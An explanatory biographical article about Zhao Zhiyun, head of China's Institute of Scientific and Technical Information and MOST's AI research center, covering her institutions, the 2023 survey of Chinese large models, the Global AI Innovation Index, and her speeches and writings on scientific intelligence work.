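# Zhao Zhiyun, director of China's Institute of Scientific and Technical Information

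## Her career and the institutions she has led

Zhao Zhiyun (赵志耘) is a Chinese research administrator. She has directed the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), a state research institute in Beijing under the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). At the same time, she has directed the ministry's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Research Center. In May 2023 she led the team behind a survey of China's large AI models, which have very many parameters (adjustable numbers) and learn from large amounts of data.

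The evidence for Zhao's posts consists of two notices from a university she visited, one news story and the byline on a journal article, all dated between 2021 and 2024. Her institutions are much better documented than she is, and her public role is hard to follow without knowing what they do.

### ISTIC and the meaning of *qingbao*

ISTIC's staff collect and analyse published information on science and technology and pass the results to decision-makers. The Chinese term for this work is *keji qingbao* (科技情报), or scientific and technical intelligence, though *qingbao* covers both "information" and "intelligence". Analysts at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, argue that Chinese authorities do not naturally separate the two ideas, which may help to explain why China and the United States treat open sources so differently. They say that the American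 system uses open sources to support classified reporting, while China turns to them first.

Zhao's *论科技情报赋能高水平科技自立自强* (2024) is about how this kind of work can serve national self-reliance in science and technology. Its Chinese title uses the term *keji qingbao*, which the English abstract translates as "scientific and technological information". ISTIC's Chinese name uses *xinxi* (信息), the ordinary word for information, while the learned society with which it publishes the journal 情报学报, where the article appeared, has *qingbao* in its name. Both words become "Information" in the organisations' English names, so the English word is a poor guide to whether a piece of work is closer to librarianship or to briefing a minister.

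ISTIC is part of a system that CSET traces to statutes of 1958 and credits with supporting China's development of nuclear and other strategic weapons. CSET estimates that some 100,000 people work in the system as collectors, analysts and field operatives, spread over separate but interlocking organisations under central direction. It says their job includes transferring foreign technology to China as well as keeping track of it. CSET was arguing for a new American center to do similar analysis, which gave it a reason to present the Chinese system at its most formidable. Its estimate also covers the whole system and doesn't show how large ISTIC is.

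ISTIC stands near the top of this network. When Zhao brought a team to Wuhan in March 2023, Wuhan University's president, Zhang Pingwen, praised the institute's "guidance and demonstration role" in the field, according to the university's *Pingwen Zhang Met with Zhiyun Zhao's Team* (2023). Such praise is customary from a host, but Zhang also thanked ISTIC for its long-term support of the university's teaching and research in information management. That support is a more concrete form of influence, because it helps shape the discipline that trains the institute's future staff.

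*Yao Changqing*, a profile on the website of STM, an international association of scientific publishers, gives a clearer picture of daily work at ISTIC, where Yao is a deputy director. Yao analyzes large sets of scientific data to inform decisions about innovation, and also works on research evaluation and scientometrics, the measurement of science through publications, citations and similar data. Yao is also executive editor of the journal *Technology Intelligence Engineering* and runs a laboratory on digital publishing under the national press regulator. On this evidence, ISTIC resembles a statistical office with a publishing arm more than a spy agency. It also makes sense that such an institute would start counting AI models as they multiplied.

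AI is now changing scientific and technical intelligence work. Practitioners met in Tianjin in November 2026 to discuss the changes. 孙, 夏 and 陈 (2026) reported on the meeting in *AI重构科技情报服务逻辑* ("AI reshapes the logic of scientific and technical intelligence services"), published in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Peng Peng, chairman of the database company Wanfang Data, warned that intelligence work will struggle to find a place in the new innovation system unless it moves from supplying material to supplying grounds for decisions. At the meeting, Wanfang launched a platform that combines a large model with a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) and covers the work from monitoring to consulting. Zhao Jingjuan, who heads the library of the Beijing Academy of Agriculture and Forestry Sciences, said the unit of work had changed from a single query to a whole task. The academy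 is building AI agents to spot emerging research topics and give technical advice on farming.

Most of these speakers were describing their own products or departments, and 孙 and colleagues give no figures for the new tools' accuracy. Still, the profession was likely to adopt language models early, because its work depends on reading more documents than any person can.

### The AI research center

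The second body Zhao has directed is named after the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. The plan is available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The cabinet called AI a new focus of international competition and a new engine of growth, but admitted that China still lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It wanted China to match the world's best by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

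"New generation" is a loose label. Wang Zhigang, then Party secretary and a vice-minister of MOST, explained it in an interview with the state news agency Xinhua the day after the release. 陈, 余 and 胡 reported the interview in *科技部副部长解读我国首个人工智能发展规划* ("Vice-minister of science and technology explains China's first AI development plan"). Wang dated the idea of AI to 1956 and said that the mobile internet, big data, supercomputing and brain science had since brought it to a new stage, marked by deep learning, cooperation between people and machines, and autonomous control, among other things. His explanation distinguishes the AI of the 2010s from earlier AI but doesn't draw a technical boundary between them.

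MOST then paid for research under the plan. For 2020, it set aside about 560 million yuan of state money for 22 research tasks, which ranged from basic theory to sensing and chips, according to *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, the guide for applicants to the ministry's major AI project. In most areas, applicants also had to find other funding. They needed at least two yuan for each yuan from the state for shared key technologies and for applications in the economy and society, and at least one for sensing and chips. Each project was to run for three to five years.

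A ministry that spends on this scale has an obvious use for people who can tell it which laboratories and companies are building what, at home and abroad. The AI research center probably serves that purpose, though this is an inference from its name and setting, and its founding date and size remain unclear. Its Chinese name (科技部新一代人工智能发展研究中心) includes *fazhan yanjiu*, "development research", meaning the study of how AI is developing. On that reading, the center does for one technology what ISTIC does for science in general, so it is natural for the two to share a director. English versions of the name can mislead, such as the business news service Yicai Global's "Research and Development Center for New Generation AI", which sounds like a laboratory that builds AI systems.

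### Her posts by date

The earliest dated record of Zhao's posts is from 29 May 2021, when she spoke with staff and students at Wuhan University's School of Information Management about intelligence work under the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021 to 2025). Wuhan University's *A Reflection on the Scientific and Technological Information Work* (2021) identifies her as a researcher, Party secretary and director of ISTIC, and director of the AI research center. In Chinese institutes, "researcher" is normally the senior research rank, comparable to a full professorship.

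She returned to Wuhan on 20 March 2023 to discuss closer cooperation between ISTIC and Wuhan University. Wang Zhuohao, ISTIC's engineer-in-chief, and Liu Zhihui, director of its support center, accompanied her. The university again gave her title as Party secretary and director of ISTIC, but this time did not mention the AI research center. The omission is not evidence that she had left the center. The meeting concerned ISTIC's business, and ten weeks later the reporter Zhang (2023), in *Beijing, Guangdong Lead China's R&D of Large Language Models, Report Shows*, identified her as director of both institutions.

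The next trace is her article in the December 2024 issue of 情报学报. She signed it from ISTIC, without a job title.

These sources cover nothing before 2021. They do not give her education, earlier employers or appointment dates, and they do not connect her with any advisory committee. She already held all three offices by the end of May 2021. It is unknown whether she came to the AI research center because she ran ISTIC, or the other way round. The first seems more likely, since ISTIC is the broader institution and the center's subject falls within its field.

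### Party secretary and director

The double title of director and Party secretary at ISTIC reflects how China runs its state institutions. The director manages the institute's work and answers for it to the ministry. The Party secretary leads the institute's Communist Party organisation, which oversees political direction and has a say over senior staff.

An institution's head and its Party secretary can be two people or one. In 2017, Wang Zhigang was Party secretary of MOST but only a vice-minister. Peng Peng, the chairman who spoke in Tianjin, also heads the Party branch at Wanfang Data. Zhao held both roles at ISTIC in 2021 and still did in March 2023. Since others also combine the roles, this alone does not show that her appointment was unusually political.

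The Party half of the title has nonetheless become more important. In *The Communist Party's Steering of China's Science, Technology, and Innovation System* (2024), IGCC at the University of California and MERICS in Berlin found that the Party was raising the standing of its secretaries inside scientific organisations, and that new rules and the secretaries' personal influence had a significant effect on management. They thought it unclear how far the change would alter the direction of research.

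Zhao was both director and Party secretary of ISTIC, so there was no separate secretary who could overrule her or be played off against her. This made it easy to assign responsibility for what the institute published under her. But we can't tell from her titles how far Party priorities shaped a particular report.

### After the 2023 reorganisation

In March 2023, the month of Zhao's second recorded visit to Wuhan, China's leadership announced a reorganisation of MOST. This was part of a wider overhaul that, according to a June 2025 analysis from the Hoover Institution, includes more central control over research administration, a new Central Science and Technology Commission, and changed roles for MOST and the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research. A ministry with a narrower or different job might well hand over, merge or close a center that studies AI.

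It is not clear whether that happened. At the end of May 2023, Zhang still described the AI research center as part of MOST, but that story came out less than three months after the announcement, too soon to be good evidence of where the center ended up.

As of late 2026, it is unconfirmed whether Zhao still runs ISTIC or the AI research center. The last dated source naming her as Party secretary of ISTIC is from 20 March 2023, and the last naming her as director of either institution is from 29 May 2023. Her byline of December 2024 shows that she was still attached to the institute, but a former director who had stayed on as a researcher could sign the same way. No successor is on record at either institution. Yao Changqing's profile doesn't settle the question, because it is undated and gives only the rank of deputy director.

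## The AI reports issued under her direction

News coverage links Zhao to two AI publications. One is a May 2023 survey of Chinese large models, written by a team she headed. The other is the Global AI Innovation Index, a yearly ranking of countries that ISTIC compiles with Peking University. She publicly explained its results in 2023 and 2024.

### The large model map report

ISTIC and the AI research center wrote the *Research Report on the Map of China's Large AI Models* (中国人工智能大模型地图研究报告) with other research institutions. They released it on 28 May 2023 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. Zhao introduced it there, according to the overseas edition of People's Daily, and Zhang names her as head of the team that produced it. It is not known how much of the text she wrote or who chose the method.

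The team used public information to list the large models that Chinese organisations had announced, counting only those with at least one billion parameters, and sorted them by place, field and type of developer. This is ordinary work for an institute of scientific and technical intelligence. The list had 79 models "according to incomplete statistics" (据不完全统计), a phrase common in Chinese official writing that China Daily used in reporting the total, so 79 is a minimum. The list also leaves out models that companies or military laboratories have not disclosed, and it relies on developers to report the size of their models honestly.

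One billion parameters was a low threshold even in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion, and Tsinghua University's ChatGLM-6B, one of the most influential open models in the survey, had about six billion. The team also counted some models that work with images or speech. English-language reports called all 79 "large language models", but the Chinese term *damoxing* (大模型) means any large model.

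Teams in 14 provincial-level regions were developing large models, with Beijing first and Guangdong second. Zhang gives Beijing 28 models and China Daily gives it 38, while both give Guangdong 20. The figure of 38 appears in both the English and the Chinese text of China Daily's story, so 28 is probably a slip. If so, Beijing and Guangdong account for 58 of the 79 models, or nearly three quarters. Beijing, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shanghai had the most models and had also bought the most AI servers over the previous three years. This doesn't show that buying servers produces models, because many of China's big technology companies and leading universities are in the same places and could explain both.

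Language models were the most common, followed by multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. The team found few models for computer vision or speech, and too little joint development between universities and companies. China Daily described the joint development as "declining cooperation" in English, but only as "still insufficient" (仍不足) in Chinese. *China launched 79 AI large language models since 2020*, a Reuters story by Li and Baptista, matches the Chinese wording. Nothing in the coverage shows that cooperation had fallen.

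More than half of the models were open source, and most of those came from universities and research institutes. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who was then chief executive of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, told China Daily that Chinese companies should not rely too much on open source. He argued that open models would limit what Chinese companies could do because they could not match what foreign companies built for themselves. He also warned that foreign owners might cut off access.

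The team saw two parallel routes to industrial use. Some developers were building general-purpose platforms, which had begun with office work and daily life and were moving into medicine, manufacturing and education. Others were building specialised models for a single field, such as drug development, remote sensing or weather forecasting. According to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), ISTIC's 2026 index report found that specialised AI companies overtook general-purpose ones in 2025, both in the number of "unicorns" (private startups worth at least $1 billion) and in the money they raised.

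### China and the United States, year by year

The team also counted American models. Li and Baptista give the figures for each year, and the running totals follow by addition.

| Year | China | United States | China, running total | United States, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 11 |
| 2021 | 30 | 30 | 32 | 41 |
| 2022 | 28 | 37 | 60 | 78 |
| 2023 (part) | 19 | 18 | 79 | 96 |

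The 2023 figures run to the end of May, according to 塔兹鲁特, in *法媒:人工智能大模型,中国3年发布79个*, the Chinese translation of a French article.

A press release summarising the findings ranked the United States first in the world throughout. That looks wrong for the number of models released in 2021, when China and the United States tied, and in early 2023, when China released one more. It is correct for the cumulative totals, in which the United States led by nine models at the end of both 2020 and 2021, 18 at the end of 2022 and 17 in May 2023.

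The press release also put the two countries' combined share of the world's large models at more than 80%. They had 175 between them, so the world total would be at most 218, and all other countries combined would have at most 43. This holds only if all the figures come from one count with one threshold, and the coverage doesn't make clear whether they do. Even with the same rules, a Beijing institute working from public information would find an obscure model in Hangzhou more easily than one in Ohio or Seoul. If it missed American models as a result, the American and world totals are too low.

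The jump from two Chinese models in 2020 to 30 in 2021 may be the most useful detail in the yearly figures. The Chinese surge therefore began well before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, although ChatGPT's success later brought in many more companies.

### What a count of models can and cannot show

Training a model with billions of parameters takes money, chips and skilled staff, so a rising count like this is good evidence that more organisations can bring these together and are entering the field. A ministry can also sort the count by place and type of developer to see where the activity is and where universities and companies are working separately.

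The model count is a poor measure of quality, because a model that barely meets the threshold adds as much to the total as the best in the country. It also doesn't measure use, since a model with millions of users and one that nobody uses after its launch each count once. It doesn't account for safety either, so a developer could release a model without testing it for dangerous behaviour and still add one to China's total.

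In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, the political scientists Ding and Xiao (2023) studied a sample of 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, a period for which ISTIC's team counted 60. They described what the most significant models could do, how government, industry and academia worked together to support them, and Chinese debates on ethics, governance and techno-nationalism. Their emphasis on collaboration seems to conflict with the ISTIC team's finding that universities and companies built too few models together. Both can be right, because the most prominent projects may well have drawn on several partners while most of the others came from a single company or laboratory. Seeing both patterns would take a broad count as well as a close study of how the leading projects came about.

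The strongest complaint about the number of models came from Robin Li, chief executive of the technology company Baidu. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said that the "Hundred Model War" (百模大战), the state media's popular name for the rush of Chinese models, had caused "a huge waste of resources, especially computing power" and that there were too many models with too few practical uses. Colville, in *Hundred Model War*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Chinese political terms, reports that China had more than 300 large language models by then. Government statisticians had judged only about 100 of them substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT. Many closely resembled one another, and an unnamed entrepreneur said companies felt they would look inactive if they didn't launch one.

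Robin Li was hardly neutral, since Baidu had its own model to sell and would have gained from having fewer rivals. There was also an argument for having many models, as developers and entrepreneurs expected competition to eliminate the weak ones and leave a few strong ones. But the complaint about computing power is hard to dismiss, because American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips. If two companies train near-identical models, a survey counts both as progress, even though the second used scarce chips to duplicate the first. Official counts could encourage such duplication by rewarding launches, though nobody has shown that the 2023 survey did.

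By July 2025, China had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025), which took the figures from a Xinhua report on that year's World AI Conference. This was not an ISTIC count, and its rules may have been quite different. If we compare the two counts anyway, China's total rose 19-fold in just over two years, but its share of the world's models changed much less, from at least 36% (79 of 218) in May 2023 to 40% in 2025. On these figures, the rise in China's total mostly reflects growth in the number of models worldwide.

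In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin recalls more than 100 models on the conference's exhibition floor in 2025 and writes that the number had fallen dramatically a year later. Regional champions survived, but consolidation was well advanced. Graylin also found that China's leading laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance, and several people there told him that the shortage of computing power left less of it for testing. One visitor's observations and conversations are thin evidence for a whole industry, but they cover what a count of models leaves out. The number of models on show fell while, on other measures, Chinese models were doing better than before.

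In ISTIC's 2026 findings, as 刘 reports them, the comparison between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the measure. American models led in coding, mathematical reasoning and work as agents, while Chinese models stood out in generating video. Chinese models had also passed American ones in downloads and in the number of new models other developers built from them. This weakens Kai-Fu Lee's 2023 warning about a ceiling on open source, although downloads measure popularity, where free models have an advantage.

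### The Global AI Innovation Index

The index (全球人工智能创新指数) addresses some of the weaknesses of a simple count by combining many measures. ISTIC and Peking University have produced it for seven years. They score 46 countries and have presented the results at the World AI Conference every year since 2021. The latest edition, from 17 July 2026, has five dimensions: basic support, resources and environment, research and development, industry and application, and international cooperation. These contain 15 second-level and 41 third-level indicators, including data centres, patents, high-impact machine learning models, open-source activity and venture capital.

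The United States came first in 2026 with 78.44 points, China came second with 60.49, and the third-placed country had about 40. According to Liu, China ranked second on all five dimensions and in the top two on 23 of the 41 detailed indicators. It still trailed in highly cited conference papers and in its stock of AI computing power, and the American lead in venture capital had grown.

| Year measured | Released | United States | China | Gap |
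|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | July 2021 | 66.31 | 50.6 | 15.71 |
| 2023 | July 2024 | 74.7 | 52.7 | 22.02 |
| 2024 | July 2025 | 77.97 | 58.01 | 19.96 |
| 2025 | July 2026 | 78.44 | 60.49 | 17.95 |

ISTIC stresses that the gap has narrowed since 2023, and its figures show this. But the gap in the 2020 index, reported in Shanghai Daily's *China a powerhouse as AI race intensifies*, was smaller than any of the later ones in the table. Measured from 2020, China would seem to have lost ground, but the 2020 scores can't be safely compared with later ones because that index had four main indicators and the later ones had five, and adding an indicator can change every score. China's ranks show a more consistent trend. China Daily's *World's top 10 countries in AI innovation* (2021) noted that China rose from third to second overall in the 2020 index, and it has stayed second since. For resources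 and environment, it ranked eighth in that index and now ranks second.

The 2025 edition detailed China's gains. More than 3,000 of its researchers had published at top conferences over five years, exceeding the American total for the first time, according to the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News. China's output of papers at leading conferences and journals had doubled since 2019, but the country was weaker in high-value patents and venture capital. The Standard's *The US China AI gap narrows a new study shows* reported that Britain came third with 36.6. China was therefore slightly further ahead of Britain than it was behind the United States.

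ISTIC has ranked the United States first every year and publishes China's weak points, which counts against the suspicion that a state institute would favor its own country. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a separate yearly study, supports the direction of ISTIC's findings. It also found a narrowing performance gap between American and Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026).

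Individual measures deserve more caution than the ranking. ISTIC reported in 2026 that leading Chinese models were on average 30.4% more efficient in their use of computing power than leading American ones. It divided each model's score on an intelligence index by the computing power used to train it. Developers usually get less improvement from each extra unit of computing power as they train larger models, so this ratio favours whoever trains with less. For example, a model that scores 60 after two units of training gets 30 points per unit, while a weaker model that scores 50 after one unit gets 50. Chinese laboratories are short of chips and may well have learned to use them better, but the ratio alone can't show how much of the difference comes from better use and how much from training with less computing power.

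Zhao's documented role in the index covers two editions. *Event showcases nation's leading role, breakthroughs in AI* (Wang, 2023) reports that she discussed the 2022 results in July 2023 as ISTIC's director-general. A year later, she said the index was meant to give a full and objective picture of AI innovation and governance around the world and to clarify where China stands. *China Is No. 2 for Global AI Innovation for Fourth Straight Year* (Liu, 2024) identifies her on that occasion as secretary of ISTIC's Party committee. No account credits her with designing the indicators or choosing their weights.

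Liu's story is also the latest dated record of Zhao in that office, more than a year after her second visit to Wuhan. By July 2026 ISTIC had a different Party secretary, Huang Qi, who presented that year's index. This doesn't establish who directs the institute, but the 2026 edition came out under at least partly new leadership, and the coverage of the 2025 and 2026 editions doesn't mention Zhao, which limits what we can attribute to her.

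### The New Generation AI Development reports

Another series, the *China New Generation AI Development Report* (中国新一代人工智能发展报告), has a title close to the name of the AI research center. Its indicators, its latest findings and any part Zhao had in it are unconfirmed. The series is easy to confuse with a ranking of Chinese provinces and cities by the strength of their AI industries, published by a think tank affiliated with Nankai University and available in English from CSET as *China's New Generation AI Technology Industry Region Competitiveness Evaluation Index*. "New generation" in the ranking's title comes from the vocabulary of the 2017 national plan, so it does not indicate a link to Zhao's center.

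## What she has said and written in her own name

Zhao's known remarks on AI come from three public events, two in 2023 and one in 2024. At each she was launching an ISTIC report, so she presented a team's findings along with her own opinions. Reporters reported only a few sentences of what she said each time. She described her profession, scientific and technical intelligence, more fully in a May 2021 talk and a December 2024 journal article.

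### China's progress and its gap with the United States

At the Zhongguancun Forum in May 2023, Zhao introduced her team's survey of Chinese large models. *China making headway in large-scale AI models* (Cheng, 2023) gives the longest account of her remarks. Zhao called the field "booming", with "several technical routes making breakthroughs at the same time", meaning that developers were succeeding with different designs and methods. She also said that China had to narrow its gap with the United States.

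The weaknesses she named included the lack of joint projects between universities and companies and the small number of models for computer vision (the analysis of images and video) and speech. Cheng reports no explanation from her for the shortage of vision and speech models. The survey's threshold of one billion parameters may partly explain it, since many good vision and speech systems of the time were far smaller. China had successful companies in both fields, so a short list of large models was weak evidence that the country was behind in either.

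She was more confident about the pace of growth. She told the forum that China had entered a period of rapid development in 2020 and was now keeping up "a similar growth trend as the US", as Zhang quotes her. Her team's yearly figures support the comparison, though they show the Chinese surge starting in 2021.

Six weeks after the forum, she presented the 2022 edition of the Global AI Innovation Index at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. She said China had risen in the rankings for networks, talent, education, "system innovations" and patents, but still trailed the United States on most other indicators. She saw "huge room for improvement in innovative scale and quality", according to China Daily's *Event showcases nation's leading role, breakthroughs in artificial intelligence* (2023). The newspaper also reported that experts at the event wanted China to aim for first place, but it did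 not quote Zhao saying so.

On 4 July 2024 she presented the next edition at the same conference. Liu reports that she named two weaknesses this time. One was the development and use of data. The other was "original innovation" (原始创新), which in Chinese science policy means discoveries and inventions that are new to the world, not improvements on other people's. Zhao also pointed out that third-placed Britain had 37.9 points, almost 15 fewer than China. China's score was closer to Britain's than to that of the United States.

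Zhao was therefore willing to describe China's weak points at events meant to celebrate its progress. But this didn't take much independence, because prominent scientists were making the same criticism at the same events. In Cheng's story, Dai Qionghai of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said that China was strong in applications but lacked innovation compared with the United States. At the 2024 conference, Ding Kuiling, the president of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told Liu that the country urgently needed more fundamental innovation. The State Council had admitted in its 2017 AI plan that China lagged in basic theory.

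ISTIC continued to make this diagnosis after Zhao was no longer its public face. At the launch of the 2026 index, Li Xiuquan, who directs the institute's research center for key fields of science and technology, again listed original innovation among China's shortcomings and added high-performance computing, 刘 reports. None of Zhao's quoted remarks on AI mentions a shortage of chips or computing power, although American export controls were already limiting China's supply. She can hardly have overlooked the subject, since she had spoken about dependence on foreign chips in 2021, so either she left it out of these presentations or reporters left it out of their coverage.

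### Governance, safety and open source

Zhao made her most direct statement on governing AI at the 2023 forum. In one sentence, she called for better planning and coordination of resources and faster basic research and innovation, "so as to actively participate in global AI governance" and to promote the "orderly development" of large models.

Taken literally, this means a country must first be strong in research if it wants a say in the rules. However, the translator may have added "so as to". Chinese officials often give recommendations as a string of parallel phrases, and if she was doing that, governance was just one more task on her list. On either reading, she was talking about China's part in making rules, and she did not say which rules she wanted.

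"Orderly" is just as open to interpretation. Chinese officials use the word to mean either complying with regulations or avoiding duplicated projects. She had just asked for better coordination of resources, so she may well have meant the second. If so, her remark was a mild early version of Robin Li's 2024 complaint that China had too many models, though Zhao is not on record as saying there were too many.

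At the 2024 launch she said the index was meant to reflect trends in AI governance as well as innovation. None of the latest edition's five headings is governance, so any measure of it would have to come under "resources and environment" or "international cooperation". Her remark suggests that she thought ISTIC should track how countries govern AI, but it doesn't indicate which approach she preferred.

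In the press reports of these three events, Zhao says nothing about AI safety, such as accidents, misuse, testing before release or the loss of human control. Elon Musk did raise the subject at the 2023 conference in Shanghai, saying by video link that a superintelligence might outsmart humans and that regulators should be ready to deal with such risks. In the China Daily story that reports his remarks, Zhao talks about rankings. Her opinion on AI safety is unknown. Her silence in these reports is poor evidence of indifference, because a reporter at the launch of a ranking will mostly want to know who is ahead, and the head of a ministry institute gives many speeches that no newspaper covers.

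Nothing links Zhao to her institute's warning about frontier AI models. In the 2026 index report, ISTIC's researchers said the models' rapid advance was adding to the risk of harm spreading beyond their developers. They put the growth in AI-driven cyberattacks in 2025 at 89%.

The same caution applies to China's plan for a world AI cooperation organisation, on which no statement from Zhao has come to light. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, according to The Standard, and ISTIC's researchers described the plan approvingly a year later. Zhao had called for China to take part in global governance two years before the proposal, but that is a more modest aim than founding a new organisation.

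An expert committee set up by MOST issued governance principles for AI in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021, the year Zhao first appears as head of the ministry's AI research center. It is unconfirmed whether she helped write either text, so neither can be taken as her own opinion.

Zhao again has no recorded position on open-source AI, meaning models that developers publish for others to use and change. Kai-Fu Lee gave the 2023 warning against relying on it. In 2021 Zhao called "open source" work strategically necessary, but she was using the term as intelligence analysts do, for information that anyone can obtain legally, such as scientific papers, patents and company announcements. Her team's 2023 survey was open-source work in this sense.

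### The Wuhan talk of 2021

Zhao gave a talk on "Intelligence and Think Tank" at Wuhan University's School of Information Management on 29 May 2021. The university published a summary in rough English two weeks later. The wording is therefore often the university's or its translator's, but the outline of her argument is clear.

She began by saying that the purpose of scientific and technical intelligence had always been to serve as "ears and eyes, top soldiers and staff officers". This is probably the profession's motto 耳目、尖兵、参谋, whose middle term means the soldiers who go ahead of the main force. Analysts should notice what is happening, scout what is coming and help the commander decide. She told the students that doing this well was hard and took a lifetime of practice. AI and big data would change the demand for the work and how people did it, but not its purpose.

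She then described whom the work serves, starting with the central government. Intelligence staff help the government identify the most important technologies, advise it on strategy, and study problems in building what the summary calls a "new national system". The phrase almost certainly translates 新型举国体制, the policy of concentrating the whole country's resources on chosen technologies.

Ministries and local governments need something more specific. The phrase "neck bottle technology" in the summary is an attempt to translate the Chinese expression *qia bozi* (卡脖子), "to grab by the neck", which refers to technologies that foreign suppliers could cut off. Zhao's examples were chips and electronics. She also wanted analysts to watch the research frontier, warn early of technologies that could disrupt whole industries, and help build an intelligence system for emergencies.

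Companies came last, but Zhao said that they could use advice on policies, industries and markets as well as technology, and that they needed the service more than government departments did, because core technology is a company's lifeblood. This is a surprising claim from the head of a ministry's own institute, but it is plausible, since misjudging a technology could put a company out of business but would not close a department. The claim was also convenient for the profession, because it gave it a large group of new customers.

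CSET's analysts view this relationship with companies differently, and count the transfer of foreign technology to China among the system's jobs. According to the university's summary, Zhao spoke about helping companies innovate and did not discuss acquiring technology abroad. But the two are hard to separate in practice. An analyst who tells a Chinese chip company which foreign patents matter most is helping it both to innovate and to learn from foreign rivals.

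She did not name the general public among her clients. This helps explain why Cheng called the 2023 survey "a rare public statement" from a research institute, although "rare" is an exaggeration, since ISTIC had been presenting its index in public every year since 2021. Institutes of this kind send most of what they write to the people who asked for it, so Zhao's public remarks on AI are probably a small and untypical sample of what she told officials.

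To serve these clients, Zhao proposed an "intelligence ecological model" for science and technology think tanks. "Ecological" translates *shengtai* (生态), which Chinese managers use much as English-speaking managers use "ecosystem". The model would join information work and policy advice in one system, so that decision-makers at every level would receive solutions. In the older arrangement, one group collects material and another, which may never have seen the originals, turns it into advice. Joining the two should shorten the path from a new paper or patent to a decision.

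Analysts who must also propose solutions may start looking for evidence that suits those solutions. Nothing in the university's summary suggests that Zhao addressed this risk, or said how she would have staffed and paid for such a think tank. The direction she chose has become common, though, and Peng Peng of Wanfang Data made much the same case in Tianjin five years later.

### The article of 2024

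Zhao published her article in the December 2024 issue of 情报学报. In the abstract she calls self-reliance in science and technology the foundation of a strong country, the key to its security and the only road to becoming a leading scientific power. Self-reliance here means developing the technologies a country most needs without depending on foreign suppliers. She argues that the intelligence profession has served China's scientific development since the profession began, and that the drive for self-reliance now puts new demands on it.

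Her answer draws on the theory of "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力), a term Xi Jinping introduced in 2023 for economic growth that comes from innovation rather than from adding more labour and capital. For an intelligence institute, that would presumably mean getting better results from data, software and skills instead of hiring more people to read documents.

From this she develops a research paradigm that she calls "four knowings in one" (四知合一). She does not list the four in the abstract, and the English version omits the phrase. It may come from Sunzi's *The Art of War*, which says that a general who knows the enemy, himself, heaven and earth will win. People in her profession often use military images, which would fit this source, but it is only a guess.

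The English abstract translates her other label for the paradigm as "efficiency-oriented", but the Chinese word *xiaoneng* (效能) is closer to "effectiveness". For an institute, effectiveness means producing reports that lead to better decisions, rather than producing many reports at low cost. That meaning fits her earlier wish for think tanks that deliver solutions.

She then sets Chinese intelligence institutions four tasks: to build high-quality information resources faster, create a "new engine" for intelligent analysis, organise the profession into a more coherent system, and train the people to run it. The Chinese word for "intelligent" here, *zhineng* (智能), is also the second half of the word for artificial intelligence. The engine is therefore almost certainly AI software for sorting and interpreting large amounts of scientific information, though the abstract contains no technical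 design. Such software needs good source material, so the second task depends on the first. Five months earlier, Zhao had named the development and use of data as one of the weaknesses of Chinese AI as a whole.

The largest change since her 2021 Wuhan talk is in the role she gives AI. In that talk, she described it as something that would change what clients wanted and how analysts worked. By the end of 2024, she was telling institutions to build it into their own analysis. In between, ChatGPT had appeared and her team had surveyed the Chinese models that might be used for this. These events probably influenced her, although she may have had similar plans earlier and not mentioned them to an audience of students.

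In the article, self-reliance is also the reason for the whole programme. In Wuhan, she had treated the technologies that foreign suppliers could cut off as one concern among several, and mainly a matter for ministries and local governments. The abstract does not mention companies, whose needs she had ranked above those of government departments. But an abstract leaves out a great deal, and an article about a national goal will naturally focus on the state.

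Some of the difference between Zhao's 2021 and 2024 arguments comes from changes in official vocabulary. She based the first on the five-year plan that had just begun, and the second on a theory that Xi had introduced the year before. Chinese officials and scholars routinely present their proposals in the leadership's current terms, and Zhao, as Party secretary of a state institute, has more reason than most to do so. The call for an analysis engine is better evidence of her thinking than the new slogans are, because it would require institutes to spend money and change how their staff work.
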